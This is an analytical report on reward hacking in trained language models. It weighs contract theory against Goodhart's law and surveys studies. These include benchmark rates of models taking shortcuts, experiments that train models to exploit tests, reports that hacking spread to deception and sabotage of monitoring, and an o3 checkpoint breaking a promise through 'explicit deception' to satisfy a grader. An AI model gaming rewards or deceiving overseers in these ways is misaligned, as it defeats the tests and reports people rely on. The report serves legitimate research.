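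### What the weights assume

An evaluation can be finite and cause no distortion, although the paper's title ties reward hacking to finite evaluation. Suppose the reward is a single number equal to the true objective, w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …, where q₁, q₂ and so on are the qualities of the output. This score satisfies the second axiom, since it is one number and there are at least two attributes. It also rewards every attribute in the right proportion, so the policy chooses the first-best.

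Wang and Huang anticipate an objection of this kind. They answer that a policy which receives only one score can improve in only one direction and has no guidance in the others. That is true, but if the score is the true objective, moving in the other directions doesn't change true value, so the designer loses information about the output but no control that she wants.

The paper uses K, its symbol for the extent of the evaluation, inconsistently. In this answer K counts the numbers that the evaluator reports, but in Proposition 1 it counts the attributes that affect the reward. If K counts reported numbers, the axiom is hard to deny, but the proposition doesn't follow from it. The proposition does follow if K counts attributes, but then the axiom amounts to assuming that the reward omits something.

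In practice, designers omit attributes or weight them wrongly, for the reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield gave in 2018. So it is reasonable to expect some distortion from any real reward. But that expectation rests on a fact about how people write rewards, which Wang and Huang's axioms don't establish.

The paper also assumes much of its conclusion in how it defines effective weights. Without a reward, every effective weight becomes (1 − λ)wᵢ. These weights are in the right proportions, and the policy always spends its whole budget, so it achieves the first-best without any reward. A reward that covers some attributes but not others can then only do harm. The best reward in this model is always zero, so the model doesn't explain why a developer would use reinforcement learning at all.

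Holmström and Milgrom's model doesn't have this problem, because its agent works harder when paid more, and the principal's gain from that effort can offset a loss on the unmeasured task. Wang and Huang's fixed budget removes any extra effort that a reward could bring, although they claim to preserve the comparative statics. The budget also makes every pair of attributes compete, so rewarding one attribute can never raise effort on another. They acknowledge that effort on one attribute may also improve another, and argue that this reduces the distortion without removing it, but their equations don't include the effect.

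The most important assumption is that the policy's own preferences match the designer's goals exactly. Suppose instead that accuracy and politeness are each worth 1 to the designer, but the policy's own weights are 1 for accuracy and 3 for politeness. With λ at 0.5 and no reward, the designer loses about 11 percent of the possible value. If she rewards accuracy at 2 and doesn't measure politeness, both effective weights become 1.5 and the loss disappears (also this report's calculation). The outcome is then first-best even though the evaluation is incomplete.

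Similarly, in Kaarbøe and Olsen's model of employment, the worker already has an incentive to impress future employers, which may pull his effort towards the wrong mix of tasks. A distorted performance measure can then serve the employer better than an undistorted one, because it pulls his effort the other way. For a language model, this means that a designer can't judge a reward without knowing what the policy tends to do before training. Wang and Huang's formula assumes these tendencies are correct, so D gives the designer no reason to check them.

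*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the starting policy central and uses no economics. It studies training against a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects each answer and sometimes accepts a wrong one. Its equations predict whether the hacked share of accepted answers will grow. The prediction depends on the training's direct bias towards hacks and on how much learning correct answers also leads the model to produce hacked ones. In its simulations, the verifier initially accepts two-thirds of answers. In one case the share of correct answers rises briefly and then declines. In another it keeps rising, and no reward hacking is evident. Both cases start with the same acceptance rate and hacked share, but they differ in the features of the answers the verifier rejects. D contains no term for rejected answers, so it could not distinguish the two cases.

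### From gaming an evaluation to degrading it

So far the policy has left the evaluation unchanged. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime. They conjecture that a sufficiently capable policy moves into a Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, in which it makes the evaluation worse. It might do this by writing answers that are harder to assess, without tampering with the evaluator's code.

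In the milder, non-strategic version of this idea, more capable policies produce longer and more complicated work, and a fixed evaluator will probably miss more of it. In the stronger version, the policy diverts part of its budget from producing quality to reducing what the evaluator can see. Wang and Huang conjecture that this benefits the policy only above some threshold of capability. Past the threshold, a more capable policy could leave the designer worse off, which they call a capability trap. They compare it to Nick Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. In their version, the policy's objective stays the same and only its budget changes.

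The paper presents these claims as conjectures and acknowledges that a proof would need further conditions. A more serious problem is that the policy in its model has no incentive to degrade the evaluation. Every measured attribute earns the policy a positive reward. If it uses part of its budget to make the evaluator stop measuring an attribute, it loses both that reward and the budget it used. The policy therefore does best to leave the evaluator alone, however capable it becomes. The partial argument for the threshold relies on a "gaming payoff" that grows with capability, but the policy's objective contains no such payoff.

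The conjecture would make more sense if some rewards were negative. A coding model that loses points whenever a reviewer finds a security flaw gains from writing code that the reviewer can't follow. To model this, Wang and Huang would have to drop their assumption that every reward weight is positive. A designer could then ask which penalties make it worthwhile for the model to confuse the evaluator, and how large a penalty can be before it has that effect.

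## Have the predictions been confirmed, in workplaces or in trained models?

Economists have tested contract theory on employees for decades and found little support for one of its most familiar predictions, that firms tie pay less closely to performance in riskier settings. Canice Prendergast reviewed the evidence in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*. Of eleven studies of executives, three found the predicted relationship, three found the opposite and five found no relationship. All three studies of sharecropping found that farmers kept a larger share of the crop where returns were riskier. Of five studies of franchising, which gives the person running a shop a large stake in its profits, three found it was more common in riskier settings and two found no relationship.

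Prendergast's explanation is that firms delegate more when they know less. A construction company that knows Canada well can tell its manager there what to do and pay him a salary. In Armenia, it doesn't know what the manager should do, so it leaves the decisions to him and ties his pay to the project's profits. In the simplest version of Prendergast's model, a worker chooses between two activities whose returns have the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Only the worker knows which is better today, and he has a personal favourite. On average, the better activity returns σ/√π more than one chosen arbitrarily. If output costs 1 more to measure than effort does, and the favourite is worth almost nothing to him, the firm should pay for output once σ exceeds about 1.8. With three activities, the threshold falls to about 1.2. Both thresholds were calculated for this report.

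The worker in this model is indifferent to risk, so the argument fits a policy in training better than the trade-off it was meant to explain away does. It suggests that a developer who doesn't know the best way to solve a problem should reward correct solutions rather than particular steps, which doesn't follow from Goodhart's law. But Prendergast adds that if measures of output are also easier to manipulate in uncertain settings, paying for output can become the worse choice there.

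In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernán-González report a laboratory test in which principals raised fixed pay and cut performance pay when output depended more on luck, as the original theory predicts. The agents nevertheless produced substantially more than in the less noisy setting. Since a policy in training has no risk aversion, the multitask prediction matters more for AI than the one about risk.

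### Bonuses for output and for test scores

To test whether a bonus for one task harms work on another, researchers have to measure the other task even though the employer doesn't. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) did this at five firms in Fujian, China, that made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. The firms inspected quality lightly and couldn't trace a faulty unit to the worker who made it. The researchers compared the output of 126 workers with and without a bonus for quantity, worth about 40 percent of base pay. They also hired inspectors to secretly check every unit and record who had made it.

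Under the bonus, productivity rose by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent. The defect figure is a relative increase, so the number of extra defects depends on how common they were before. The effect was concentrated among workers on a flat hourly wage, whose productivity rose by 29 percent and whose defect rate rose by 97 percent. Workers who already earned piece rates became only 3.7 percent more productive, with no statistically significant change in defects.

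Goodhart's law fits the fall in quality but does not predict the difference between the two groups. If proxies fail under heavy optimisation, one might expect quality to fall more among the piece-rate workers, who now had two reasons to hurry. Contract theory can explain the difference, but only with extra assumptions, because with the quadratic costs used earlier, a bonus adds the same amount of effort whatever the worker already earns per unit. Hong and colleagues add assumptions about how the cost of effort rises, and suggest that the piece-rate workers were already near their limits. The researchers did not assign base pay at random, so other differences between the factories may also have contributed.

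Earlier studies found less distortion, and several found none. Hong and colleagues say this is because employers in most of those studies could see the unrewarded work. In an experiment at one of the same factories, a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality on tasks where managers could observe it. Another experiment paid an economics journal's referees for prompt reports. The reports came faster, and the recommendations to the editor, who knew the referees' identities, got no worse. But the comments to the authors, who didn't know the referees' identities, became slightly shorter.

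Contract theory therefore better explains when neglect occurs. An employee may keep up unpaid work because his employer can see it and might promote or dismiss him. That incentive is absent for a policy in training, because what developers notice about its answers affects it only once they change the training. So the reassuring workplace studies may be a poor guide to trained models.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, also tested the teacher bonuses that Holmström and Milgrom discussed. They ran a randomised trial in government-run rural primary schools in Andhra Pradesh, India. After two years, students in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than those in the control schools. These students did better on both conceptual and mechanical questions, and even in subjects that carried no bonus.

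This result is hard to reconcile with the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It fits the multitask model if the subjects are complements, but a decline would have fit equally well if they were substitutes. The result would be stronger evidence for the model if someone had used it to predict the direction of the effect before the trial.

A trial in 230 Pakistani schools came closer to testing why a measure distorts effort. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) compared pay tied to test scores, pay tied to a manager's evaluation, and no incentive. Both kinds of incentive raised test scores by similar amounts. Students' other outcomes were worse under test-score pay than under managers' evaluations, although this comparison alone can't show whether test-score pay harmed those outcomes or managers' evaluations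 improved them. Teaching quality fell under test-score pay, while teachers' attendance rose under managers' evaluations. Using variation within each scheme, Andrabi and Brown attribute most of the effects to the noise and distortion in the two contracts. This supports Baker's distinction between noise and distortion. It also gives an employer an alternative to weakening the bonus, which is to tie it to a manager's evaluation. She could not have inferred from Goodhart's law alone that this would raise scores as much as test-score pay.

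### Economic models and AI risk

The economist Robin Hanson has used this literature to argue against a forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who described two ways AI could go badly wrong. In one, society gets better at pursuing what it can measure and slowly loses things it can't measure. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Hanson took both to imply enormous agency rents, meaning what an agent gains beyond the least it would accept for the job. He argued that economists' models give strong evidence against rents that large.

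Christiano replied that his scenario requires only ordinary rents. These rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and people could become richer too while losing their share of influence over the future. People would be worse off in absolute terms only if conflict followed. He compared this to the rise of China, which he thinks benefits Americans unless it leads to conflict.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson assessed the dispute in 2020 and concluded that principal-agent models are consistent with AI systems earning some rents, but have no bearing on what the systems would do with them. The models might help estimate the size of the rents. Rents tend to be higher when tasks are harder to monitor, while competition between AI systems, which are easy to copy, would tend to lower them.

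Carlier and Davidson thought principal-agent models helped even less with a different worry, that designers will give a powerful system a flawed goal without foreseeing a catastrophic way to achieve it. The vast majority of these models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out this kind of accident. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a hypothetical AI system rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide. The principal expects it to store carbon and doesn't know of a chemical reaction that would reduce carbon dioxide but also kill everyone. Garrett replied that such a case is easy to model, and suggested that economists give it little attention because the conclusion follows so immediately from the assumptions.

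Carlier and Davidson gave other reasons for caution. Despite an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Results in this field also depend heavily on each model's assumptions, so they may not carry over to a new setting. And most models assume that somebody can enforce the contract, which may not be possible with a very powerful system.

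Economists' models exclude some disasters, so the absence of those disasters from the models is only weak evidence against them. Goodhart's law doesn't settle the dispute either. Ben Garfinkel, who also studies AI risk, has observed that people seem to have used more proxies, and optimised them harder, since the industrial revolution, yet life has improved.

### Reward hacking in finished models

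Two 2026 comparisons of finished models provide partial evidence, although neither varied which attributes the reward measured. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four developers multi-step tasks that required tools, such as processing data or speeding up a program. Each task had an honest solution and at least one shortcut. The share of runs with a shortcut ranged from 0 percent for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

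DeepSeek-R1-Zero shares its architecture and pretraining with DeepSeek-V3, which took shortcuts in only 0.6 percent of runs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, whereas V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples. The two training pipelines also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Some of the benchmark's smaller figures are doubtful. With the sample sizes the paper describes, a single shortcut in one family of tasks would produce a rate above 1 percent, yet the paper reports rates as low as 0.3 percent. The large gaps between groups of models are more trustworthy.

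Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks without adding new shortcuts. The median honest solution took 23 tool calls in the hard versions, compared with 12 in the standard ones. All 13 models took more shortcuts on the hard versions, as these five show:

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
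| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

In economic terms, honest work came to require more effort relative to cheating. Goodhart's law doesn't account for the effort of doing the job properly, so this result looks more like a prediction of contract theory. But Thaman explains it by how easily a model's search finds each strategy, and that explanation doesn't require the model to dislike effort. The hard versions also had tighter time and memory limits, so models may have cheated when they couldn't finish honestly.

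Shortcuts were also more common in longer chains of tasks. They were rare in chains of one or two steps, rose sharply at five, and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first that a model can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. The rise is only indirect evidence for Wang and Huang's claim that more tools lead to more hacking, because Thaman lengthened the work without adding tools. Making the tests harder to exploit cut shortcuts from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with no significant change in success. Both theories support better measurement, so this result does not favour either.

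*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of open-weight models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring more often, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Much of the training had used coding and mathematics problems, which suggests that habits learned in training carry over most strongly to similar tasks. However, some of the earlier models were not capable enough to exploit the more complicated settings.

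Contract theory and Goodhart's law both predict that training on a flawed reward will produce more hacking. A test of reasoning effort might have distinguished them better, because a model that cheats to save effort should cheat less when it can reason more. Instead, all six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. However, the two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning at all.

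The evidence on capability is also mixed. Rogero cites two reports in which more capable models generally hacked more, each with an exception for one developer's models, and a third in which more capable models hacked less. These reports don't clearly support either Goodhart's law or Wang and Huang's conjectured capability trap.

### When a gap in the reward is not enough

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking on purpose. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable test and trained Qwen 3 models on them by reinforcement learning. Across many variations of the experiment, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks. Some of the apparent hacking turned out to be faulty attempts at real solutions, which passed because the tests were weak.

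The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen fell below 5 percent. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's weak tendency to carry hacking over to new problems also explains the slow learning, but has not tested this.

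A standard contract model assumes that the agent knows its options and chooses the best, so if a reward can be exploited, the agent should exploit it. In training, a policy must produce the exploit before the reward can reinforce it. If the policy does so once in a million answers on average, a run of 100,000 answers has about a 10 percent chance of including the exploit. At once in a thousand, the run would include it about 100 times (calculations added here). This is equally a problem for the standard contract model and for any reading of Goodhart's law on which every optimised proxy soon fails.

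An exploit may not be deliberate at first. In a later experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and sampled its answers during training. Early on, most of its successful exploits on new problems followed reasoning that didn't mention exploiting anything. Later in training, that share was only about 17 percent. The model learned from examples rather than rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same would happen under reinforcement learning.

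Other models learn to hack more easily. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B by reinforcement learning on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. Both models reliably learned to hack and kept hacking on tasks with a different structure. The contrast with Qwen suggests that a designer needs to know the starting policy as well as the reward, though the training tasks also differed.

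### What happens to unrewarded attributes?

These hacking rates don't measure whether a particular unrewarded quality rises or falls. Some evidence on that comes from a reward model that OpenAI used to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. Rogero recounts that it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures. Models trained with it mentioned them more, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, which reinforced the tendency. Nobody wanted more of these mentions, but answers containing them tended to score higher, so the increase matches the covariance rule derived earlier. Goodhart's law also fits, since the score had become a worse measure of personality.

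Honesty is a more important case. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research after they learned to hack rewards. Yudelson and Ivanov's models also learned to hack, but did not become egregiously misaligned. So rewarding exploits can be associated with large or small changes in conduct that the reward doesn't measure. A multitask model can fit both cases by assuming different links between cheating and other misconduct, but that explains little unless somebody measures the links beforehand.

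Anthropic's most successful remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, which reduced the wider misconduct. A contract model that includes only rewards and effort costs would not predict this, because the instruction need not change either. One possible explanation is that permitted cheating isn't associated with dishonesty in the way that forbidden cheating is. If so, the instruction changes the correlation between cheating and dishonesty, and the covariance rule would predict less spillover. Rogero notes that the reason the remedy works is still poorly understood.

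### An experiment to separate the theories

A better test would set the correlation between two attributes in advance and then reward only one. The design and figures below are this report's own proposals. Suppose a model answers questions with short essays, and a grader counts the caveats and supported facts in each. The researchers collect many essays for each question and select three sets that match in the average and spread of each count. Within each question, the correlation between facts and caveats is −0.5 in the first set, 0 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, then check that the copies' own essays have the intended correlations.

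Next they train all three copies with the same KL penalty and a reward for facts alone. The grader must not raise an essay's fact score for containing caveats, or it would reward caveats by accident. Under the normal-distribution model, when facts have risen by one standard deviation, caveats should have changed by −0.5, 0 and 0.5 standard deviations respectively. With 400 independent essays before training and 400 after, the standard error of each change would be about 0.07 standard deviations. The researchers would still need several training runs per copy, because runs from the same starting point can differ.

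Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms don't predict these three changes unless someone adds a rule about correlations. If caveats fell in all three copies, the sign prediction would be wrong. If the prediction held, the experiment would support looking at correlations before choosing a reward. It would not by itself support contract theory, because the same rule follows from ordinary statistics.

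A length limit could separate those two explanations. Suppose each fact or caveat takes about 20 words and the limit is 200 words, so an essay has room for ten. The copy with a correlation of 0.5 starts with an average of four facts and two caveats, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation predicts one extra caveat for every two facts that training adds, until the essay is full at about 6.7 facts and 3.3 caveats. After that, a model of competing tasks predicts that each further fact will displace a caveat, leaving one caveat at nine facts, whereas the initial correlation would have predicted 4.5.

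The turn would be gradual, since some essays would reach the word limit before others, and it might not come at all if the policy learned to write more concisely. Researchers could use the word limit to predict the turn before training started, whereas remeasuring the correlation during training would detect it only once it had begun.

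## Do trained models pursue reward?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a flawed reward as a conflict of interest because they assume that the system acts to increase its reward. The CoastRunners boat is an example of the cobra effect only if the same assumption holds. If the assumption is wrong, changing the reward will change the policy's behavior only after further training, whereas an employee who learns that his bonus now depends on something else can work differently the next day.

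### Reward as an update

The best-known argument against the assumption comes from Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, starts from what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, each sampled answer y changes the network's weights by

η · R(y) · ∇ log π(y).

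∇ log π(y) is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely, R(y) is the reward, and η is the step size. The reward multiplies the update, so a reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. The policy can be trained this way without receiving the reward as an input, representing it or having it as a goal. Turner makes this argument in words rather than with the formula, which is standard.

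Turner compares this to going out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Most of those thoughts were about the friends, the nearby shop and the slice on the plate, so the person becomes more inclined to act on thoughts like these. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, they would instead become more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner accepts that an agent can come to pursue reward this way, but thinks the most direct route requires the agent to already be making decisions for the sake of reward.

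He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In the pizza example, it would rather have the reward without eating than eat without the reward. The agent doesn't need an explicit concept of reward to qualify. Turner guesses in a footnote that most people, unless very hungry, would take the pleasure without the pizza, though he doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal.

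Training selects policies for high reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce policies that pursue it. Turner's analogy is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, though few people make that their goal. Selection also can't separate things that always occur together. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

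Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner thinks they don't apply, because real agents can't explore everything the theorems require. A person won't necessarily travel across the world for cocaine just because it would be extremely rewarding. An agent may even avoid such rewards deliberately. For example, a robot trained to put away rubbish might realise that pressing its own reward button would train it to press the button again. If it cares about putting away rubbish, it has a reason not to press it.

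Turner later narrowed these claims. In November 2022 he withdrew the general statement that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain situations. In September 2023 he limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not build a model of the world to plan with. He had also acknowledged in the original essay that he had not analysed policies that start out as pretrained language models, which are now the most important case.

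### Can training produce a policy that plans for reward?

In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano objected that a policy which understands the world well will usually score higher by choosing actions for their expected reward than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the first approach over time, unless the reward matches task completion perfectly. Lukas Finnveden added that when people supply the rewards, an AI system can almost always score slightly higher by working out what they will rate most highly.

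A larger mismatch makes this happen faster. Suppose a policy aims at the tests on 1 percent of its attempts and at the intended result on the rest. The two aims earn the same reward except on 2 percent of tasks, where aiming at the tests earns 1 and aiming at the result earns 0. If each round of training multiplies the odds of an aim by exp(0.1 × its average reward), the two become equally common after about 2,300 rounds, or about 230 if the mismatch is on 20 percent of tasks (our calculation). But if the policy never aims at the tests, its odds of doing so stay at zero. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner contributed to the essay, made this last point in the comments, where he said that training has no gradient towards a line of thought the agent never tries.

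Steven Byrnes argued that the early stages of training could determine whether an agent pursues reward. Reward and task completion go together in the first examples, so the agent might come to want either or both. If it wants the task done and understands its own training, it may avoid experiences that would teach it to want reward. Daniel Filan doubted this because training in a complicated environment also rewards trying new things, and that habit would lead the agent to the experiences it was trying to avoid.

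The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects, more fundamentally, that a training method that does no planning can still produce a policy that plans. Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If someone swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behavior, as Turner's account predicts. But if the same method trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, and the network receives its past rewards as input, then once trained it switches levers after perhaps five wrong pulls, even though its weights are frozen.

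The second network behaves as though it were estimating where the reward is. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the good lever gives a reward three times in four and the bad one once in four, and the network starts with a 1 percent probability that they have been swapped. Each unrewarded pull of the lever that used to be good triples the odds of a swap. The odds reach 81 to 99 after four such pulls and 243 to 99 after five, when changing levers becomes the better choice. A policy-gradient method has therefore produced a policy that responds to reward without further training.

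This answers anyone who infers from the training method alone that the policy can't pursue reward. It doesn't show that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because getting the reward is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between the task and the reward. Gwern also points out that other algorithms search for reward directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, looks ahead through possible moves for those most likely to win. Turner concedes this by restricting the claim to model-free methods, but Gwern considers those methods a narrow and largely obsolete class.

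### Gaming the task and wanting the reward

Many readers thought that reward hacking in the language models of 2025 refuted Turner. He replied in a follow-up that the term covers two different things. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem is gaming the specification, because it has found an unintended way to produce output that scores well. A reward optimiser would try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the function that calculates it. Turner thinks that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming.

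Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment that led a version of Claude through progressively worse kinds of gaming, ending with a chance to alter its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model altered it in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong and general drive to tamper with reward. It is weaker evidence about whether a model chooses ordinary actions because it expects them to be rewarded. Turner counts that as reward optimisation too, and says nobody yet knows how to test for it reliably.

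A model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be talking loosely about doing well, or repeating a phrase learned from stories about AI. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Turner retracted one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before the system had a concept of reward. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have reward-related reasoning that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He now considers reward optimisation more likely, partly because a model may learn the stereotype that clever AI systems pursue reward and apply it to itself.

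He still expects that ordinary training will not produce it, and he has said what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish an RL-trained system that, when it must choose between more reward and completing the task, chooses more reward more than 70 percent of the time in varied settings. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, not from instructions or demonstrations. The system would also have to interfere with the reward signal, for example by changing stored scores or deceiving whatever assigns them. A second prediction also requires that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour, not what the model had read about misbehaving AI.

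The line between the two kinds of reward hacking is less clear than these criteria suggest. A reward comes at the end of a chain that runs from the work, through the tests and the score, to the update. A model that edits the tests interferes later in this chain than one that special-cases its code, but earlier than one that overwrites the score.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

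In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, rather than trying to identify its ultimate goals. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output. They call this dependence reward-seeking, and it requires the model to represent the grader in some way. By this definition, the CoastRunners boat was not reward-seeking, even though it scored many points.

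There was already evidence that models think about graders. Højmark and colleagues describe a test in which the user asked for an odd number, but a note attached to the prompt assigned the reward to even numbers. A checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a version saved partway through training) disregarded the user's request. On tests designed to provoke this behavior, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so they took at least some of those actions without mentioning graders.

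The same paper reports that a monitor reading the internal activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. It also reports that steering Claude Fable 5's activations against its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is evidence that the model uses the representation to earn reward.

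Stating the grader's preference in the prompt makes a poor test, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 did, and submitted the style that users were said to prefer. Højmark and colleagues therefore teach the model what the grader prefers by fine-tuning it on invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. They fine-tune two copies of a model, each on about 9,200 documents. The first copy's documents describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. None of the documents describe how a model behaves, so neither copy has an example to imitate.

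The researchers used opposed preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference at a time, models drew inferences from it about what everyone else wanted. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions. If the documents state that users want the opposite of what the grader wants, the model can't satisfy the grader as a way of serving users.

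For a coding feature f, the grader gap is

R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f),

where R is the share of answers with the feature. A model that always sided with the grader would score 1, one that always sided with the rival −1, and one that ignored both 0. For most comparisons the researchers first convert each rate to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), because a rate that is already close to 0 or 1 has little room to move.

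The researchers tested the method on three versions of the open model GPT-OSS 120B, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps pointed to the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame that version's training, not the method, because the original model already favoured the grader.

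A second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original GPT-OSS 120B to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. These figures cover only the choice between comprehensions and loops. The documents didn't mention any of the exploits the models had learned, so training on particular cheats seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. The larger rise for GPT-OSS also agrees with Redwood's impression that the training affected it more strongly than it affected Kimi.

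### How the gap grew during training

In their main experiment, Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run for o3 that included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, using three features of coding style and 14 sets of tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader grew over the run in all three comparisons. The gaps between the other three changed much less, so the model had not simply become more obedient to whatever it read about.

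For each rival, they estimated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap had grown between the first and last checkpoints. This estimate accounts for chance in the sampled answers but not in the fine-tuning, which they did once per condition. When they repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed within 4 points of each other, though any two runs shared more than 80 percent of their documents. The gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but on a set of coding problems with ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

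Later checkpoints might just remember the documents better. In the longest reasoning on ten of the task sets, the last checkpoint mentioned the documents about 11 percent of the time and the first about 1 percent. The average gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. But that filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the first checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets, so the check is weak.

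Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues ran a version with more at stake. A model had to finish a coding task with an editing tool that required administrator rights, and a supervisor would grant these only if the model promised never to use the tool. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

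| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

(The last two columns are calculated here from the reported rates.)

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion changed its behavior little, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as a clear example, the model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, and went ahead with what it called "explicit deception". A second test, in which a model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences, also showed a small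 gap early in the run and a large one late.

The late checkpoint reacted to news about a reward before any training on that reward, much as an employee reacts to a new contract. The early checkpoint did so far less. Researchers therefore need to measure how strongly a given model responds this way, since they can't infer it from the use of reinforcement learning alone. The increase between checkpoints also fits a possibility that Turner raised in 2022. If training covers many kinds of task, thoughts about reward may be useful in all of them, while habits specific to one task are strengthened only in that task.

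All of this evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from checkpoints without the safety training a released model gets. A large gap shows only that the grader influences the model more than the leadership does, and some party the researchers didn't include might influence it more than either. When they find no gap in a new model, they can't easily tell whether it is indifferent to graders or didn't absorb the documents.

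### Valuing reward or using it

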